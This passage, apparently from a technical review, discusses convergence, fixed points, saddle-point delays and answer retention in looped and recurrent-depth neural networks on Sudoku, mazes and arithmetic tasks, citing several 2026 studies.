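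Disagreement between disguised versions of a puzzle might therefore indicate a wrong answer, although Ren and Liu report only the accuracy of the vote. In Sudoku, a simpler check is whether the grid breaks the rules or changes a given digit. This makes a wrong fixed point easy to recognise, even though the network cannot leave it.

### Too easy to solve

HRM had the opposite problem on puzzles that were almost complete. When Ren and Liu gave it grids with only one row or one cell missing, it often found the answer within two updates and then replaced it with a wrong one. It kept the correct answer on only about 75 per cent of these puzzles, and sometimes it never filled in a single missing cell correctly.

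These puzzles are out-of-distribution because they are easier than anything in training. HRM's training method calculates each weight change from a single update, which it can do because it assumes that the state stops moving once the answer is right. The answer did stay the same on hard puzzles that the network solved, but the assumption failed on easy ones.

Adding a simplified copy of every training puzzle, with some of the missing digits filled in, removed these failures and raised accuracy on the hard puzzles from 55.0 to 59.9 per cent. Stability on familiar puzzles had therefore been a poor predictor of stability on unfamiliar ones, even though those were easier.

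### Long delays near almost correct answers

A hidden state that lingers in one region may still move on. *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (Lai, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the states of recurrent-depth models often spend a long time near saddle points before escaping. Decoding the hidden states at these points gave nearly correct answers. In Sudoku, these were grids with a few repeated digits, and in mazes, they were routes into dead ends.

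The delay depends on how close the state comes to the saddle point. Suppose each update multiplies the distance along the escaping direction by 1.1. A state that comes within 0.01 along that direction needs about 48 updates to reach a distance of 1, and a state that comes within 0.0001 needs about 97. The decoded answer may not change during this time. A monitor that accepts any answer that stays the same for 20 updates would then accept one that is almost right but still wrong.

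Lai and colleagues studied these delays on Sudoku, mazes, arithmetic puzzles and visual puzzles, using different models. For each problem, they chose two random directions in the space of hidden states and ran the model from a 200 by 200 grid of starting states along those directions. They coloured each starting state by the number of updates until the decoded answer stopped changing. The maps were smooth for easy problems but **fractal** for hard ones, with fine detail that reappeared under magnification. On hard problems, a tiny change in the starting state could therefore change the delay enormously.

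These maps show regions of equal delay, not the basins of different attractors. The researchers left out any map in which fewer than 90 per cent of starting states reached the model's final solution. Their statistics therefore describe how long models take when nearly all runs end in the same place, and give little information about how often models end at a wrong fixed point.

To measure the detail in a map, Lai and colleagues divided it into small boxes, computed −Σ p ln p for each, where p is the share of the box with a particular delay, and averaged the results. A box with a single delay scores 0, and one split evenly between two delays scores 0.69. Harder problems, which took more updates on average, had higher scores. Part of this relation follows from how the score is defined. If no run takes more than 3 updates, a box can contain at most three different delays and score at most 1.10,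 whereas delays of up to 100 updates allow scores up to 4.61. The repeated detail under magnification is better evidence that the pattern is fractal.

The researchers also followed a small model as it learned to solve eight equations in eight unknowns, modulo 3. Early in training, the model had many stable fixed points, most of them wrong, and each state moved smoothly to a nearby fixed point. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong fixed points lost stability and became saddle points. Accuracy rose abruptly, and the fractal delays appeared at the same time.

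In that model, getting stuck and getting delayed were stages of the same development. This suggests a way to tell them apart when the state has almost stopped changing on an unfamiliar problem. The eigenvalues of the update's Jacobian at that state show whether it is near a saddle point, where more updates may help, or a stable fixed point, where they will not.

### Language models that repeat their layers

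Looped language models apply the same stack of Transformer layers several times before they predict the next token. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) followed the hidden states of four such models (Ouro, Huginn-0125, Parcae and a modified Llama) through 128 loops on school mathematics questions. The hidden states of all except Ouro quickly approached a fixed point, where each loop ends in the same state as the previous one, while Ouro's continued to drift.

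The state still changes within a loop. Suppose a loop has two layers, one that adds 1 and one that halves the result. Starting from 1, the state goes to 2 and back to 1 in every loop. The state after each layer has its own fixed point, and together these points form a cyclic trajectory. The layers' attention patterns also stabilised, so each layer did much the same thing in every loop.

Input injection seems to be important for this stability. In untrained models, most designs were stable with it and none without it. Blayney and colleagues cite published results in which Ouro, which has no input injection, gets worse when run for more loops than it had in training, while Huginn-0125 stays equally good or improves.

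Two models with different designs and training data are weak evidence, so the researchers trained a series of small models that differed in one number, ρ. If one ignores the nonlinear part of the update, the state follows

h(k+1) = ρ h(k) + b,

where b depends on the input. With ρ = 0.25, the state settles at 1.33b within a few loops. With ρ = 1, it grows by b at every loop, so it is 16b after 16 loops, the longest run in training, and 128b after 128 loops.

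The trained models followed the same pattern. With ρ = 1, the states continued to grow, and perplexity rose when the models ran for more loops than in training. With ρ = 0.25, both stayed steady. The growing states resemble those of the original Mamba-2 on long texts, but here the researchers had built the cause into the model.

Blayney and colleagues describe the link between stability and extrapolation as preliminary. The controlled models had about 140 million parameters, and the test measured perplexity rather than reasoning. Steady perplexity also shows only that extra loops do no harm. Showing that a stable model can benefit from them would require problems that it fails with 16 loops and solves with more.

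### Answers that appear and then fade

A network can compute the right answer without retaining it through further updates. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, gave looped Transformers the complete rules of a small machine with 4 to 8 internal states, along with a list of 32 actions. The network had to work out the machine's final state and last output. Training used one loop per action and scored only the answer after the last loop.

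The networks were right every time after 32 loops, but their accuracy fell to 61 per cent after 33 loops and 22 per cent after 64. Training had not required them to keep an answer. When the researchers instead scored one randomly chosen position in each sequence, always after the last loop, the networks had to hold earlier answers until then. Networks trained this way still got 99.8 per cent of final answers right after 64 loops.

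The answers that faded had come from a real computation. After eight loops, Zhou and colleagues replaced the hidden vector for the eighth action with the vector from another sequence, where the machine was in a different state. When they read each answer at the loop where it first appeared, every later answer had changed to the one that followed from the new state, in all 237 usable pairs and in each of ten networks. Someone who read the answers only after 64 loops would have concluded that most of these networks could not do the task.

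A network's hidden state can keep changing after its answer is correct and stable, in ways that the readout does not show but later steps need. In the networks that kept their answers, the researchers froze each position as soon as its answer became readable, and final accuracy dropped from 100 to 4.1 per cent. Waiting two to four loops longer before freezing avoided this drop. A published maze network that never lost a correct answer behaved in the same way. It solved none of 32 mazes when each pixel was frozen as soon as its answer appeared, but all 32 when each pixel was frozen four updates later.

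Readable intermediate answers are not a reliable sign of extrapolation either. Zhou and colleagues compared the networks scored at random positions with others scored only on the final answer, after a varying number of loops. After 64 loops, all 32 intermediate answers were still readable in 96.0 per cent of sequences for the networks scored at random positions, and in 29.6 per cent for those scored only on the final answer. But on sequences twice as long, the networks scored only on the final answer got 93.0 per cent of final answers right, compared with 82.7 per cent for the others. There were only three networks of each kind, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

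### When a settled answer is the right one

Convergence does not guarantee a correct answer. Suppose a network updates its hidden state h by the rule h → (h + g(x))/2, where g is any function of the problem x. The state converges to g(x) from every starting point, so the network's alignment score is 1 for any choice of g. If g gives the right answer on familiar problems and the wrong one on unfamiliar problems, the network converges equally well on both.

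Convergence is a good sign when the update leaves only right answers unchanged. This is possible for prefix sums, where the first output must equal the first bit and each later output must equal the one before it, flipped if the new bit is a one. Only one set of outputs satisfies this rule, however long the string is, so a network that corrects every violation and changes nothing else can stop only at the right answer.

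Dead-end filling works the same way in a maze without loops, but not in a maze with loops. HRM's update left some illegal grids unchanged and altered some legal ones. A researcher who knows the task's rule can test a network for both faults by starting it from states that represent correct and nearly correct answers and checking which ones it leaves unchanged.

For some tasks, the state should not settle. Anil and colleagues give the example of a weather simulation, where running longer does not improve the forecast for a particular day. If each update represents an hour, tomorrow's forecast is the state after 24 updates, and a network that reached a fixed point would predict the same weather from then on. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether stable limiting behaviour helps or restricts reasoning in language models.

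If a network is supposed to settle, reaching a stable fixed point shows that more updates will not change its answer. Whether one can trust that answer depends on how often settled answers are wrong on problems of the same kind. Few settled answers were wrong for the prefix-sum networks trained with random starting states, even on long strings, but all of them were wrong for both maze networks on mazes with a loop.
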